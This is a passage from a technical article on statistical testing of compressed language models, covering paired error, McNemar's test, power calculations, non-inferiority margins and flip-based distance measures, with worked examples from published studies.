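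Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the problem by simulation. They chose true accuracies at random, generated test results for 3 to 100 questions, and counted how often the interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. On small tests with grouped questions, even the clustered intervals were too narrow.

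For a single score, they recommend two replacement intervals. One is the Wilson interval, which can't go below 0% or above 100%. It runs from 83% to 99% for 29 right answers out of 30, and from 89% to 100% for 30 out of 30. The other is a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely and updates on the results. After S right answers out of N, the probabilities for the true accuracy follow a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 30 out of 30, the Bayesian interval also starts at about 89%.

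Miller recommends the normal approximation for tests with many questions, where all these intervals nearly agree. Bowyer and colleagues reply that it is hard to know in advance how many questions are enough, and that the alternatives take almost no extra computing. For a single score, there is little reason not to use the Wilson interval.

### Why overlapping error bars are the wrong test

Suppose a baseline and a compressed model answer the same 2,000 questions. The baseline gets 1,360 right, or 68%, and the compressed model 1,320, or 66%. Their standard errors are 1.04 and 1.06 points, so their 95% intervals run from 66.0% to 70.0% and from 63.9% to 68.1%. The intervals overlap, but that alone doesn't show that the fall is noise.

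Overlap is a poor test even when two models answer different questions. Independent errors partly cancel, so they don't simply add up:

SE(difference) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of two confidence intervals, 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84. They overlap, yet a direct test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.03, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

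In the 2,000-question example, this formula gives an error of 1.49 points. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 4.9 points to a rise of 0.9, so the result still looks like noise. But the formula is for two separate sets of questions, and here both models answered the same ones. Wang compares this with school exams. If one pupil scores 50% this year and another scored 60% last year, last year's exam may have been easier, but that can't explain the gap if both sat the same exam.

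### The two-by-two table and the paired error

A paired comparison starts by sorting the questions according to how both models did:

| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline right** | 1,240 | 120 (losses) | 1,360 |
| **Baseline wrong** | 80 (gains) | 560 | 640 |
| **Total** | 1,320 | 680 | 2,000 |

For each question, let D be the baseline's mark minus the compressed model's mark. D is 1 for a loss, −1 for a gain and 0 for the 1,800 questions whose mark did not change. Its average is the fall in accuracy, (120 − 80)/2,000 = 0.02. Its square is 1 for every flip and 0 otherwise, so the average square is the share of flips, 200/2,000 = 0.10. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

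Var(D) = flip share − (fall in accuracy)² = 0.10 − 0.02² = 0.0996

Dividing the variance by 2,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.71 points, less than half the unpaired figure. The 95% interval is now a fall of 0.6 to 3.4 points, so the loss no longer looks like noise.

Miller reaches the same result by another route. The variance of a difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

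where the covariance measures how far the two models' marks rise and fall together. In the example, their correlation is 0.77. The unpaired formula leaves out the covariance, as if knowing that the baseline got a question right told us nothing about the compressed model. If that were true, about 885 marks would have flipped instead of 200. Kübler and colleagues estimate that for a typical compressed model, with an accuracy near 50% and flips on about 10% of questions, ignoring the correlation makes the error 2.2 times too large.

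The two totals alone can't reveal the paired error. Each row of this table is consistent with scores of 68% and 66%:

| Losses | Gains | Paired standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 120 | 80 | 0.71 |
| 462 | 422 | 1.49 |
| 680 | 640 | 1.82 |

*Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* gives the general rule for methods tested on the same data. The error bar on the difference between two scores is at least the difference between their separate error bars and at most their sum. When the separate bars are the same size, the lower limit is zero, so any gap between the scores could be significant.

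The same problem affects the ten-question fall on GPQA-Diamond. Ten losses and no gains would be strong evidence of harm, but 30 losses and 20 gains would be weak evidence. Testers should therefore publish both counts, as Zhuang and colleagues recommend. Zhuang and colleagues had not kept their own question-by-question results, so they could not publish the counts or run a paired test.

Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most benchmarks, the paired error of a difference was about the same as the error of one model's score. A reader who has only the totals can use this as a rule of thumb. For the 2,000-question example, the rule gives about 1.04 points, which is too high but closer than 1.49. The rule will tend to overstate the error for a compressed model, because Wang mostly compared different models, and a compressed model usually agrees with its baseline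 more often than two unrelated models agree with each other.

Grouped questions can still be a problem in a paired comparison if flips occur together within a group. A passage that is hard for both models adds nothing to the difference. But suppose the 2,000 questions came from 400 passages with five questions each, and compression flipped whole passages, turning 24 from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right. The counts would still be 120 losses and 80 gains, but Miller's clustered version of the paired error would be 1.58 points, and the 2-point fall could easily be chance. This is an extreme case, but testers can check for grouped flips by calculating the clustered error from the differences D.

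### McNemar's test

The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for this kind of table in 1947. It uses only the flips. If compression has made the model neither better nor worse on average, a flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss. The 1,800 questions with unchanged marks don't show whether the model got better or worse, but they are still needed to express the loss as a percentage.

Two hundred tosses of a fair coin give 100 heads on average, with a standard deviation of √200/2, or 7.1. The observed 120 losses are 2.83 standard deviations above that average. McNemar's original statistic is the square of this number. With *b* losses and *c* gains, it is

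(b − c)² / (b + c) = 40² / 200 = 8

Testers compare the test statistic with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable, and get a p-value of about 0.005. The test is two-sided, so it counts a surplus of either gains or losses.

Kübler and colleagues, who applied the test to compressed models, use an exact one-sided form instead. It adds up the probabilities of every result at least as bad as the one observed:

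p-value = Σ (from k = 120 to 200) C(200, k) / 2²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.003

Here C(200, k) is the number of ways to get *k* heads in 200 tosses. The calculation doesn't use a normal approximation. A one-sided test suits someone who only wants to know whether the model got worse, and Greenland and colleagues agree that a one-sided question calls for a one-sided p-value. The tester has to choose the direction before looking at the results, because choosing it afterwards would double the chance of a false alarm.

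Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, argue against the exact version of the test because it is too cautious. They calculated the false-alarm rates of several versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, using two-sided tests and a 5% threshold. The exact version's rate never exceeded 3.7%, so it misses more real differences than it needs to. The normal version's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but was never above 5.4%.

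They prefer the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Its false positive rate stayed below 5% in every scenario, although no theorem guarantees this. In a medical study of 21 children, with seven changes in one direction and one in the other, the exact test gave a p-value of 0.070 and the mid-p test gave 0.039, so only the mid-p result was significant at the usual 5% threshold.

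With 200 flips, the choice between the exact test and its mid-p version hardly matters, since mid-p lowers the one-sided p-value only from 0.0028 to 0.0023. It can matter on a benchmark like AIME, where compression may flip only a few marks. The exact test is better for someone who needs a guaranteed limit on false alarms, and the mid-p version is better for someone more worried about missing a loss.

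### What a p-value means

The p-value of 0.003 means that if losses and gains were equally likely and the flips were independent, 200 flips would include 120 or more losses about three times in 1,000. It does not mean that there is a 0.3% chance that compression did no harm, or a 99.7% chance that it did. The American Statistical Association warned against this reading in a statement on p-values (Retraction Watch, 2016). The calculation assumes that compression did no harm on average, so it can't show how likely that assumption is.

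A small p-value can also have other causes. Greenland and colleagues stress that the test depends on every assumption behind the calculation, including how the researchers ran the study and chose what to report. If the compressed model ran with a different prompt, the extra losses may be real but unrelated to compression. If a team tests 20 compressed models and reports only the worst, a p-value below 0.05 is unsurprising, because chance alone would produce an average of one such result in 20 tests.

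A p-value also does not measure the size of a loss. With 200,000 questions and the same share of flips, a fall of 0.2 points would give almost the same p-value as the 2-point fall in the example. With 200 questions, a 2-point fall from 12 losses and 8 gains would give a one-sided p-value of 0.25. The p-value would be high because the test is short, and the compressed model could still be 2 points worse.

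## Detecting a small loss, and what a claim of no loss requires

With enough questions, a paired test can detect a loss of well under one point. Kübler and colleagues at Amazon ran McNemar's test on up to 25,282 questions per model. Most tests of compressed models use far fewer questions, so finding no significant loss is weak evidence that there was none.

### A test with 25,282 questions

The team tested quantized versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion weights), as well as a version of Llama-3.1-8B pruned to the 2:4 pattern. The questions came from six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions), the reasoning collection BBH (5,761), the difficult mathematics set MATH (5,000), GPQA (1,192), the multi-step reasoning set MuSR (756) and IFEval (541). The team left out MATH for the 70B model because the marking program could not read the model's answers properly,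 so that model was tested on 20,282 questions.

The table gives some of the results. The p-values come from an exact one-sided test on all the questions together.

| Version | Fall in accuracy, in points | Standard error | Marks flipped | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, same model run again | −0.02 | 0.07 | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| Llama 8B, same model on older GPUs | −0.14 | 0.10 | 2.7% | 0.92 |
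| Llama 8B, FP8 weights and activations | −0.04 | 0.19 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit weights only | 0.11 | 0.13 | 4.5% | 0.21 |
| Llama 8B, FP8 KV cache | 0.79 | 0.19 | 9.0% | 0.00002 |
| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | 1.73 | 0.22 | 12.6% | below 0.00001 |
| Llama 70B, FP8 KV cache | 0.29 | 0.14 | 4.2% | 0.025 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit weights and activations | 0.61 | 0.14 | 4.2% | 0.00001 |
| Mistral, 4-bit weights | 0.87 | 0.21 | 10.6% | 0.00001 |

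The first two rows involve no compression. The team reran the uncompressed 8B model four times: with the same command, with different serving software, on one GPU instead of eight, and on an older type of GPU. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of marks flipped, but none of the runs showed a significant loss. In the rerun with the same command, all 331 flips were on MATH and IFEval, where the model writes out its answers.

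Small benchmarks can make such harmless changes look important. On the older GPUs, the model's MuSR score rose by 0.53 points because four answers changed from wrong to right and none changed from right to wrong. A rule that rejected any model whose score moved by half a point would reject this one because of those four questions.

The FP8 KV cache is a harder case, because its 0.79-point fall is small enough for many papers to call negligible. The 8B model lost 1,241 marks and gained 1,042, a surplus of losses that chance would almost never produce. With FP8 weights and activations, it lost 1,095 marks and gained 1,106. The two versions had nearly the same number of flips, and only one got worse. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the number of flips from their direction:

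change in score = flips × (2f − 1) / N

where *f* is the share of flips that are gains. That share was 50.2% for FP8 weights and activations and 45.6% for the FP8 KV cache.

One drop was too large to be a plausible effect of compression. The 70B model with 4-bit weights fell from 57.2% to 17.7%, while the other two 4-bit models lost less than two points. Kübler and colleagues reran some of the questions on the same model in different software and saw a much smaller drop, so they suspect a bug in vLLM, the program used to serve the model. The test left no doubt that the answers had got worse, but the second program was needed to show that the compressed weights were probably not the cause.

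### Combining several benchmarks

Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to turn results from several benchmarks into one p-value.

The pooled test adds up the losses and gains from every benchmark as if they came from one large benchmark. Each question counts equally, so MMLU-Pro gets nearly half the weight. The test works best when compression does similar damage on every benchmark, but gains on one benchmark can cancel losses on another.

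The largest-drop test looks for damage in one place. For each benchmark, it calculates

z = (losses − gains) / √(losses + gains)

and keeps the largest value. With the FP8 KV cache, the 8B model had 448 losses and 347 gains on MATH, so z was 101/√795, or 3.6. A value that high has a probability of about 0.0002 on a single benchmark, but the worst of six benchmarks will look bad more often than that. A simulation allows for this. It tosses a fair coin for every flip on every benchmark, records the largest z, and repeats the process many times. The p-value is the share of simulations with a largest z at least as high as the real one, here 0.0009.

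Fisher's method calculates a p-value for each of the *T* benchmarks and combines them:

X = −2 Σ ln(p_i)

If compression did no harm, X follows a chi-square distribution with 2T degrees of freedom. Strong evidence of harm can therefore come from several fairly low p-values or from a single very low one.

The team compared the methods in simulations with up to 20 benchmarks and flips on 10% of questions. When 52% of the flips on every benchmark were losses, the pooled test detected the damage most often. When 58% of the flips on one benchmark were losses and the other benchmarks were unharmed, the largest-drop test did best. Fisher's method came between them in both cases.

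The pruned model lost 6.3 points on MATH and 3.5 on MMLU-Pro but gained 8.1 on MuSR and 5.4 on IFEval. The pooled test let the gains offset the losses and gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹, while Fisher's method gave about 10⁻³⁵. Both p-values are highly significant, but with a tenth as many questions, the choice of test could have determined whether the result was significant.

McNemar's test works only when each answer is scored as right or wrong. For graded answers, or for averages over several attempts at a question, Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test. They take the difference between the two models' scores on each question, reverse its sign at random, and average the results. Repeating this many times shows how large an average difference chance could produce. On TruthfulQA, where they scored answers by their word overlap with reference answers, 4-bit weights lowered the 8B model's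 average from 59.2% to 55.3%. The permutation test gave a p-value of 0.00001. Converting the scores to right or wrong first raised the p-value to 0.042, because the conversion discards the size of each change.

They also used this test on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, averaging 24 attempts at each question from GPQA and the 2025 AIME. An FP8 KV cache lowered the score by 0.16 points, which was not statistically significant. Cutting the model's context from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 caused a significant drop of 7 points.

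### The smallest loss a test can detect

Zhuang and colleagues recommend calculating, before running a test, how small a loss it could reliably find. If the models are equally good, the paired standard error is about √(ρ/m), where *m* is the number of questions and ρ is the share whose marks flip. A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a difference when the observed change exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A true loss of exactly that size would pass this threshold only half the time, because the observed loss is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. To pass it 80% of the time, the true loss has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The smallest detectable loss is therefore

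δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(ρ/m)

With 500 questions and flips on 10% of them, the smallest loss the test has an 80% chance of finding is 2.80 × √(0.10/500), or about 4 points. That 80% is called the test's power. The test can still find a smaller loss, but the chance drops quickly, to about 29% for a 2-point loss.

Halving the detectable loss takes four times as many questions, as it does for the standard error. Zhuang and colleagues give these totals:

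| Share of marks flipped | To detect 0.5 points | 1 point | 3 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15,680 | 3,920 | 436 | 157 |
| 10% | 31,360 | 7,840 | 871 | 314 |
| 20% | 62,720 | 15,680 | 1,742 | 627 |

A one-sided test needs about a fifth fewer questions, because 1.64 replaces 1.96 in the formula. With Kübler and colleagues' full set of questions, a one-sided test could detect a loss of about 0.5 points at the flip rate they saw with the FP8 KV cache.

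Nobody knows the flip share before running the test. In Kübler and colleagues' main experiment, it ranged from 3% to 21% among the compressed models, excluding the one with the suspected bug. It also depends on the format. On MMLU-Pro, 4-bit weights flipped 10% of the 8B model's marks in the main experiment but 21% when the model wrote out its answers. Differences in flip share can make a smaller gain stronger evidence than a larger one. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of video question answering, gives an example in which, with the same number of questions, a 3-point gain between systems that rarely disagreed was better evidence than a 3.5-point gain between systems that often did.

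Zhuang and colleagues solve this by writing down an assumed flip share in advance, keeping the mark for every question, and then checking the assumption against the upper end of the Wilson interval for the observed share. Suppose a tester assumed 10% and saw 60 flips in 500 questions, or 12%. The upper end of the interval is about 15%, which raises the smallest detectable loss from 4.0 to 4.9 points, and the tester has to judge the results by the larger figure.

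The team's own pilot shows the limits of a small test. It tested four models on four benchmarks before and after 4-bit quantization, with 500 questions for each comparison. The 16 changes in score ranged from a fall of 3.2 points to a rise of 1.0. If 10% of answers changed between right and wrong, the smallest detectable loss was 4 points, and none of the falls was that large. If only 5% changed, the limit was 2.8 points, and the largest fall, for OPT-2.7B on WinoGrande, exceeded it. The team kept no question-by-question records, so they can't tell which assumption was right.

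Some of the comparisons could hardly have shown a loss, because the two smallest models scored between 24% and 27% on MMLU and ARC-Easy in 16-bit form, about what guessing achieves on four options. The two larger models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, scored 0.4 to 0.8 points lower on all four benchmarks after compression. Drops in all eight comparisons suggest a small real loss, though the comparisons are not independent because each model's four results share the same weights. Detecting a loss of 0.8 points on one benchmark would take about 12,000 questions at a 10% flip share.

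### Noise from prompts and marking rules

More questions do not help if the two models run under different conditions. Zhuang and colleagues tried three prompt templates for MMLU questions and found that the choice changed a model's score by 2 to 10 points. The largest effect of quantization in their pilot was 3.2 points. They conclude that testers should fix the template before comparing models, and try several to see how much the result depends on it.

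That is good advice, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. Each template was tested on only 50 questions, so a 10-point difference was five answers. If changing the template randomly switched a fifth of the answers between right and wrong, the best and worst of three equally good templates would differ by nearly 8 points on average.

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), the uncompressed Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 23.2% on GSM8K under one rule for extracting the final answer from its text and 56.6% under another, although the text was identical. In a small follow-up on the same model, changing the test software's settings flipped 0.8 to 1.6 times as many marks between right and wrong as quantization did. The original and compressed models therefore need the same marking rule and settings.

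### Leaving out questions that never flip

McNemar's test uses only the flips, so questions whose marks never change add running time but no evidence. Kübler and colleagues suggest leaving them out when testing many versions of a model.

The team ran the uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B ten times on MMLU-Pro with a little randomness in its answers. On 5,604 of the 12,032 questions, its mark never changed. Dropping such questions nearly halved the test but kept 2,116 of the 2,472 flips caused by 4-bit weights and 1,662 of the 1,864 caused by the FP8 KV cache.

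Scores on the shorter test no longer measure accuracy on MMLU-Pro, and the same surplus of losses looks like a larger percentage drop because there are fewer questions. The shorter test also leaves out every question that the baseline reliably gets right, where a flip can only be a loss, so it could miss a fault that made the model fail easy questions. It is best for sorting through many candidates, with a full test for the one that people will use.

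### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

A test with only ten questions will probably give a high p-value even if compression has made the model slightly worse. A high p-value is therefore not proof that compression was harmless, since it can also mean that the test was too short.

Singh measured how often published results are inconclusive. He collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its baseline for which question-by-question scores were public. For each, he checked whether the two models differed significantly and whether the evidence was strong enough to show that any change was within 2 points in either direction.

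| | Models compressed by the community, mostly from 2023 | Llama-3.1 models compressed by Red Hat |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Significant difference | 27% | 6% |
| Change shown to be within 2 points | 5% | 17% |
| Neither | 69% | 78% |

Far fewer answers changed between right and wrong with the newer models, but most comparisons were still inconclusive, partly because Singh counted each subject or subtask separately and many of these have few questions. The share of conclusive comparisons would be higher for whole benchmarks. But a reader who took "no significant difference" as proof of equality would have called the two models equal in about 1,200 comparisons that did not show they were.

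### Testing against a margin

Non-inferiority testing reverses the usual burden of proof. The tester chooses a margin, which is the largest acceptable loss. The starting assumption is that the loss is at least that large, and the compressed model passes only if the evidence rules this out.

In practice, this takes one extra calculation. The upper limit for the loss is

upper limit = observed loss + 1.645 × standard error

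If the true loss were as large as the margin, the upper limit would fall below the margin only 5% of the time, so a limit below the margin is good evidence that the loss is acceptable. The table applies a margin of 1 point to three of Kübler and colleagues' results and to an invented test of 500 questions with 25 losses and 25 gains.

| Version | Observed loss | Upper limit | Significant loss? | Shown to be under 1 point? |
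|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, FP8 weights and activations | −0.04 | 0.27 | No | Yes |
| Llama 8B, FP8 KV cache | 0.79 | 1.10 | Yes | No |
| Llama 70B, FP8 KV cache | 0.29 | 0.52 | Yes | Yes |
| Invented 500-question test | 0.00 | 2.33 | No | No |

A plain significance test gets the last two rows wrong. The 70B model probably got slightly worse, but by less than the margin. In the invented test, the measured loss was zero, but the true loss could still be 2 points.

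The margin has to be based on how the model will be used, not on the results. Kübler and colleagues did not set one, so the 1-point margin here is only an illustration. With a margin of 1.5 points, the 8B model with an FP8 KV cache would pass too, and someone who chose the margin after seeing the data could make almost any model pass. A wide margin can also make a claim of no loss nearly meaningless. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark, used a margin of 10 points to compare models' scores in English and Korean. All 12 models passed, including four with significant differences of up to 4.8 points. Few people would accept a compressed model that had lost 4.8 points.

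*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) uses a different standard, calling compression "task-lossless" if accuracy stays within the normal variation between runs of the uncompressed model. The paper puts this variation at about 1% of the score when the model samples its answers. This ties the margin to variation that users already tolerate. But run-to-run variation averages out over many uses and a loss from compression doesn't, so a model can stay within the normal range and still give more wrong answers on average. The standard is also easier to meet on a short benchmark, where scores vary more.

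### How many questions a claim of no loss needs

Singh gives a formula for the number of questions:

questions = flip share × ((1.645 + 0.842) / margin)²

The calculation assumes that the true average effect of compression is zero. For a 2-point margin and the median flip share in his collection, it gives 749 questions for GPQA, 1,184 for GSM8K and 2,164 for MMLU. GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs fewer questions because compression flips a smaller share of its marks. Even so, GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions are enough only for a margin of about 4 points. Narrowing the margin from 2 points to 1 raises the MMLU total to 8,656.

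These totals give an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test, which only has to rule out a loss. They are too low for the equivalence test Singh intends them for, which also has to rule out a gain of 2 points. Each half of that test would fail 20% of the time, so the model would pass both only 60% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 39% more questions, or roughly 3,000 for MMLU. Either test needs still more questions if there is a small real loss. With a 2-point margin and a true loss of 1 point, the total is four times as high.

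Singh also checked 16 claims, from research papers, model cards and software documentation, that a compressed model was as good as its original. None had a margin set in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six quoted a measured result. None came with the question-by-question marks that a reader would need to check the claim.

Eleven of the 16 claims came with enough detail to assess, and by Singh's formula ten of these were tested on enough questions for a 2-point margin. The eleventh, from the original GPTQ paper, was tested on 1,838 questions when the formula required 2,010, and it would have met the requirement with a slightly lower flip share. Singh had to estimate every flip share from other models, so these results are approximate. They suggest that many authors could have supported their claims with little extra work by naming a margin and publishing the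 marks.

A passing result applies to the compressed model that was tested, not to the method that produced it. Singh compressed four models with GPTQ and AWQ, using five random samples of calibration text for each, and compared the two methods on MMLU and GSM8K. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the better method depended on the sample. On MMLU, changing the calibration sample moved scores by more than the standard error from the choice of questions. Anyone who claims that a method is lossless should therefore test several compressed models made with it.

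### Testing many versions and tasks

Suppose a team tests 20 compressed versions on six benchmarks each. Even if no version got worse, about six of the 120 tests would give a p-value below 0.05. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.0004. This reduces false alarms but makes real losses harder to detect. With 500 questions, 10% of which flip between right and wrong, the smallest detectable loss rises from 4.0 to 6.2 points.

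Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real losses. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

Kübler and colleagues adjusted for the number of benchmarks but not for the number of models. They tested 13 compressed versions and counted a loss as significant if any of their three combined tests gave a p-value below 0.05. For a single model, this rule could produce false alarms up to 15% of the time, although the rate was lower in their simulations. By this rule, the 8B model with 8-bit weights also got significantly worse, although its overall score fell by only 0.11 points. The evidence came mainly from GPQA, where the model had 17 losses and 4 gains, and the largest-drop test gave a p-value of 0.014. With 13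 versions tested, one result like that is not surprising.

The same problem affects their conclusion that the tests can identify a loss of 0.3 points with confidence. That conclusion rests on the result for the 70B model with an FP8 KV cache, which had a pooled p-value of 0.025. This loss is not among the six that remain significant after applying Holm's method to the 13 pooled p-values. The smallest of the six is the 0.61-point loss of the 70B model with 8-bit weights and activations.

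If a team tests 20 compressed versions of a model and picks the one with the best score, that score is probably partly luck, so the measured loss will tend to be too small. Testing the chosen version again on new questions removes this bias. A claim that a model passes all of six benchmarks needs no correction for the number of tests, because a single failure is enough to reject it. But the claim is hard to prove. If each test has an 80% chance of passing a model that has lost nothing, and the tests are independent, that model will pass all six only 26% of the time.

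## Measuring how far the compressed model has moved

A compressed model can pass a non-inferiority test and still answer many questions differently, because the answers it newly gets wrong and those it newly gets right offset each other in the score. To find out how much has changed, testers need a measure in which the changes don't cancel, such as flips, KL divergence or total variation. People often report perplexity for this purpose, but changes can cancel in it too.

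### Four measures on a small example

This example uses a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, and two short texts that both continue with A. The table gives the probabilities of A, B and C, in that order.

| | Baseline | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| First text | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 |
| Second text | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 |

The baseline's most probable token is right only for the first text, and the compressed model's is right only for the second, so both have an accuracy of 50%. The baseline gives the two actual tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the compressed model gives them 0.4 and 0.5, so both also have a perplexity of 1/√(0.5 × 0.4), or about 2.24.

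But both marks have flipped, one in each direction:

flip share = (losses + gains) / number of questions = 2/2 = 100%

Total variation adds up the changes in probability and halves the sum, because whatever one token loses, others gain. With p for the baseline's probabilities and q for the compressed model's,

TV = ½ Σ_i |p(i) − q(i)|

which is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1 + 0) = 0.1 for each text. As Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, explain, this is the smallest share of probability that has to move to turn one model's prediction into the other's.

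KL divergence weighs each token by the baseline's probability and uses the ratio between the two models:

KL = Σ_i p(i) × ln(p(i) / q(i))

For the first text, KL is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5), or 0.022, and it is the same for the second. KL is zero only when the two predictions are identical.

Because KL uses ratios, a rare token can affect it strongly. Suppose the baseline gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and compression cuts C to one in a million and adds the difference to A. A is still the most probable token, and only 1% of the probability has moved, so total variation is 0.01, a tenth of its value in the first example. KL is 0.082, nearly four times its value in that example. Qamar and colleagues prefer total variation partly for this reason. They also use Jensen-Shannon divergence, a variant of KL that has an upper limit because it compares each model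 with the average of the two.

Researchers average KL and total variation over many positions in a text. At each position, both models usually read the same earlier tokens, even where one of them would have written something else. If each model read its own output instead, the comparison would mix differences between the models with differences between their inputs.

A token change is a position where the original and compressed models have different most probable tokens. Not every token change is a flip, because a change from one wrong token to another is still marked wrong.

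### How averages stay level

Quantization seems to produce cancelling errors in real models too. Dutta and colleagues plotted how four quantization schemes changed the log-probability that Llama-2-13B assigned to each token in a set of Wikipedia articles. The changes were spread fairly evenly on both sides of zero, so they mostly cancelled out in the average that determines perplexity.

They also added random noise directly to the model's log-probabilities. With the strongest noise, perplexity stayed at 5.70, while KL rose to 5.67 and the share of tokens the model predicted correctly fell from 61.3% to 21.5%. This experiment exaggerates how poorly perplexity detects severe damage, since such noise leaves perplexity unchanged only if the noisy probabilities aren't rescaled to add up to one. A real compressed model always rescales them, through softmax, and noise this strong would then raise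 its perplexity sharply. Small errors can still cancel out in perplexity.

Two models with equal accuracy can also get very different sets of questions right. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) work out the limits in *The Illusion of Equivalency*. If both models have an accuracy of *a*, the share of questions they both get right can be anywhere from 2*a* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) up to *a*. With an accuracy of 60%, the range is 20% to 60%. At the lower end, 40% of questions go from right to wrong after compression and another 40% go from wrong to right, so 80% of the marks change.

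Rababah and colleagues recommend reporting the share of questions that both models get right, which they call correctness agreement. It is harder to interpret than the flip share because it can't exceed the baseline's accuracy. If a model has 30% accuracy and compression doesn't change it, the agreement is only 30%.

Real models fall well inside these limits. Of the 1,707 comparisons that Singh collected, 145 had exactly the same accuracy before and after compression. In 128 of those 145, some answers had still flipped between right and wrong. The median share of flipped answers across all 145 was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and another 34 went from wrong to right. Singh points out that exact ties are more likely to happen by chance on a test this short.

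Across the whole collection, the median flip share was 12.0% and the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, a ratio of about five. This ratio depends heavily on the length of the tests. If 12% of marks flipped in random directions, the median change in accuracy would be about 2.3 points on a test of 100 questions (a ratio of about five) and 0.23 points on a test of 10,000 (a ratio of about 50).

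### The first large count of flips

Dutta and colleagues introduced flips as a measure for compressed large language models, though they cite a similar measure for BERT, an older and smaller model. They tested five chat models with 6 to 70 billion weights, using six quantization schemes and seven question-answering tasks. The table shows their MMLU results for two of the models, with accuracy changes in points.

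| Quantization | Llama-2-7B: accuracy | Flips | Llama-2-70B: accuracy | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights, GPTQ | +0.08 | 0.60% | −0.01 | 0.26% |
| 8-bit weights and activations, LLM.int8() | −0.30 | 4.15% | −0.55 | 3.32% |
| 8-bit weights and activations, SmoothQuant | −2.36 | 13.62% | −0.24 | 3.73% |
| 4-bit weights, AWQ | −0.62 | 7.50% | −0.76 | 4.05% |
| 4-bit weights, GPTQ | −0.58 | 8.26% | −0.45 | 4.26% |
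| 4-bit, bitsandbytes | −1.51 | 10.65% | −0.78 | 5.65% |

Accuracy mostly stayed within about 2 points of the baseline, while up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The researchers call the changes in accuracy negligible, but as Kübler and colleagues point out, that judgement ignores chance error. On MMLU, the smaller model with SmoothQuant lost about 1,120 correct answers and gained about 790, a difference that chance would almost never produce. A paired test of accuracy would have detected this damage without any distance measure.

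The larger model with SmoothQuant is a better example of what accuracy can miss. About 280 of its answers went from right to wrong and 245 from wrong to right. That difference could easily be due to chance, but one answer in 27 had switched between right and wrong.

Easier tests had fewer flips. The 4-bit bitsandbytes versions of the chat models had flips on 5.7% to 10.9% of MMLU questions, but only 3.8% to 6.7% of PIQA questions, where the baselines scored much higher. As the researchers pruned more weights from Llama-2-13B with Wanda, flips on MMLU rose steadily while accuracy barely changed.

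The count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including them would raise the highest figure in the table from 13.6% to 20.9%. Dutta and colleagues exclude them partly because users may not care which wrong answer they get, and partly because two models that write out their answers rarely make exactly the same mistake.

A compressed model may have changed even if its flip share is zero. Qamar and colleagues tested two small models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Both models answered yes to every question, at 16 bits and at every compression level down to 2 bits. No answer could therefore flip between right and wrong, and accuracy stayed at 62.2%, the share of questions whose correct answer is yes. Flips are informative only if the baseline model's answers depend on the questions.

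### Why gains nearly balance losses

Losses and gains come surprisingly close to cancelling. Llama-2-70B answers 63% of MMLU questions correctly, so it has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. Any change to a right answer also makes it wrong, while only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right.

Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between the model's two most likely options. Compression mostly changes answers where that gap is narrow. The gap averaged 0.76 when Llama-2-70B was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so wrong answers change more often. With 4-bit bitsandbytes quantization, 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones changed.

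These figures nearly account for the result:

- Losses: 5.0% of the 63.2% of answers that were right is 3.2% of all questions.
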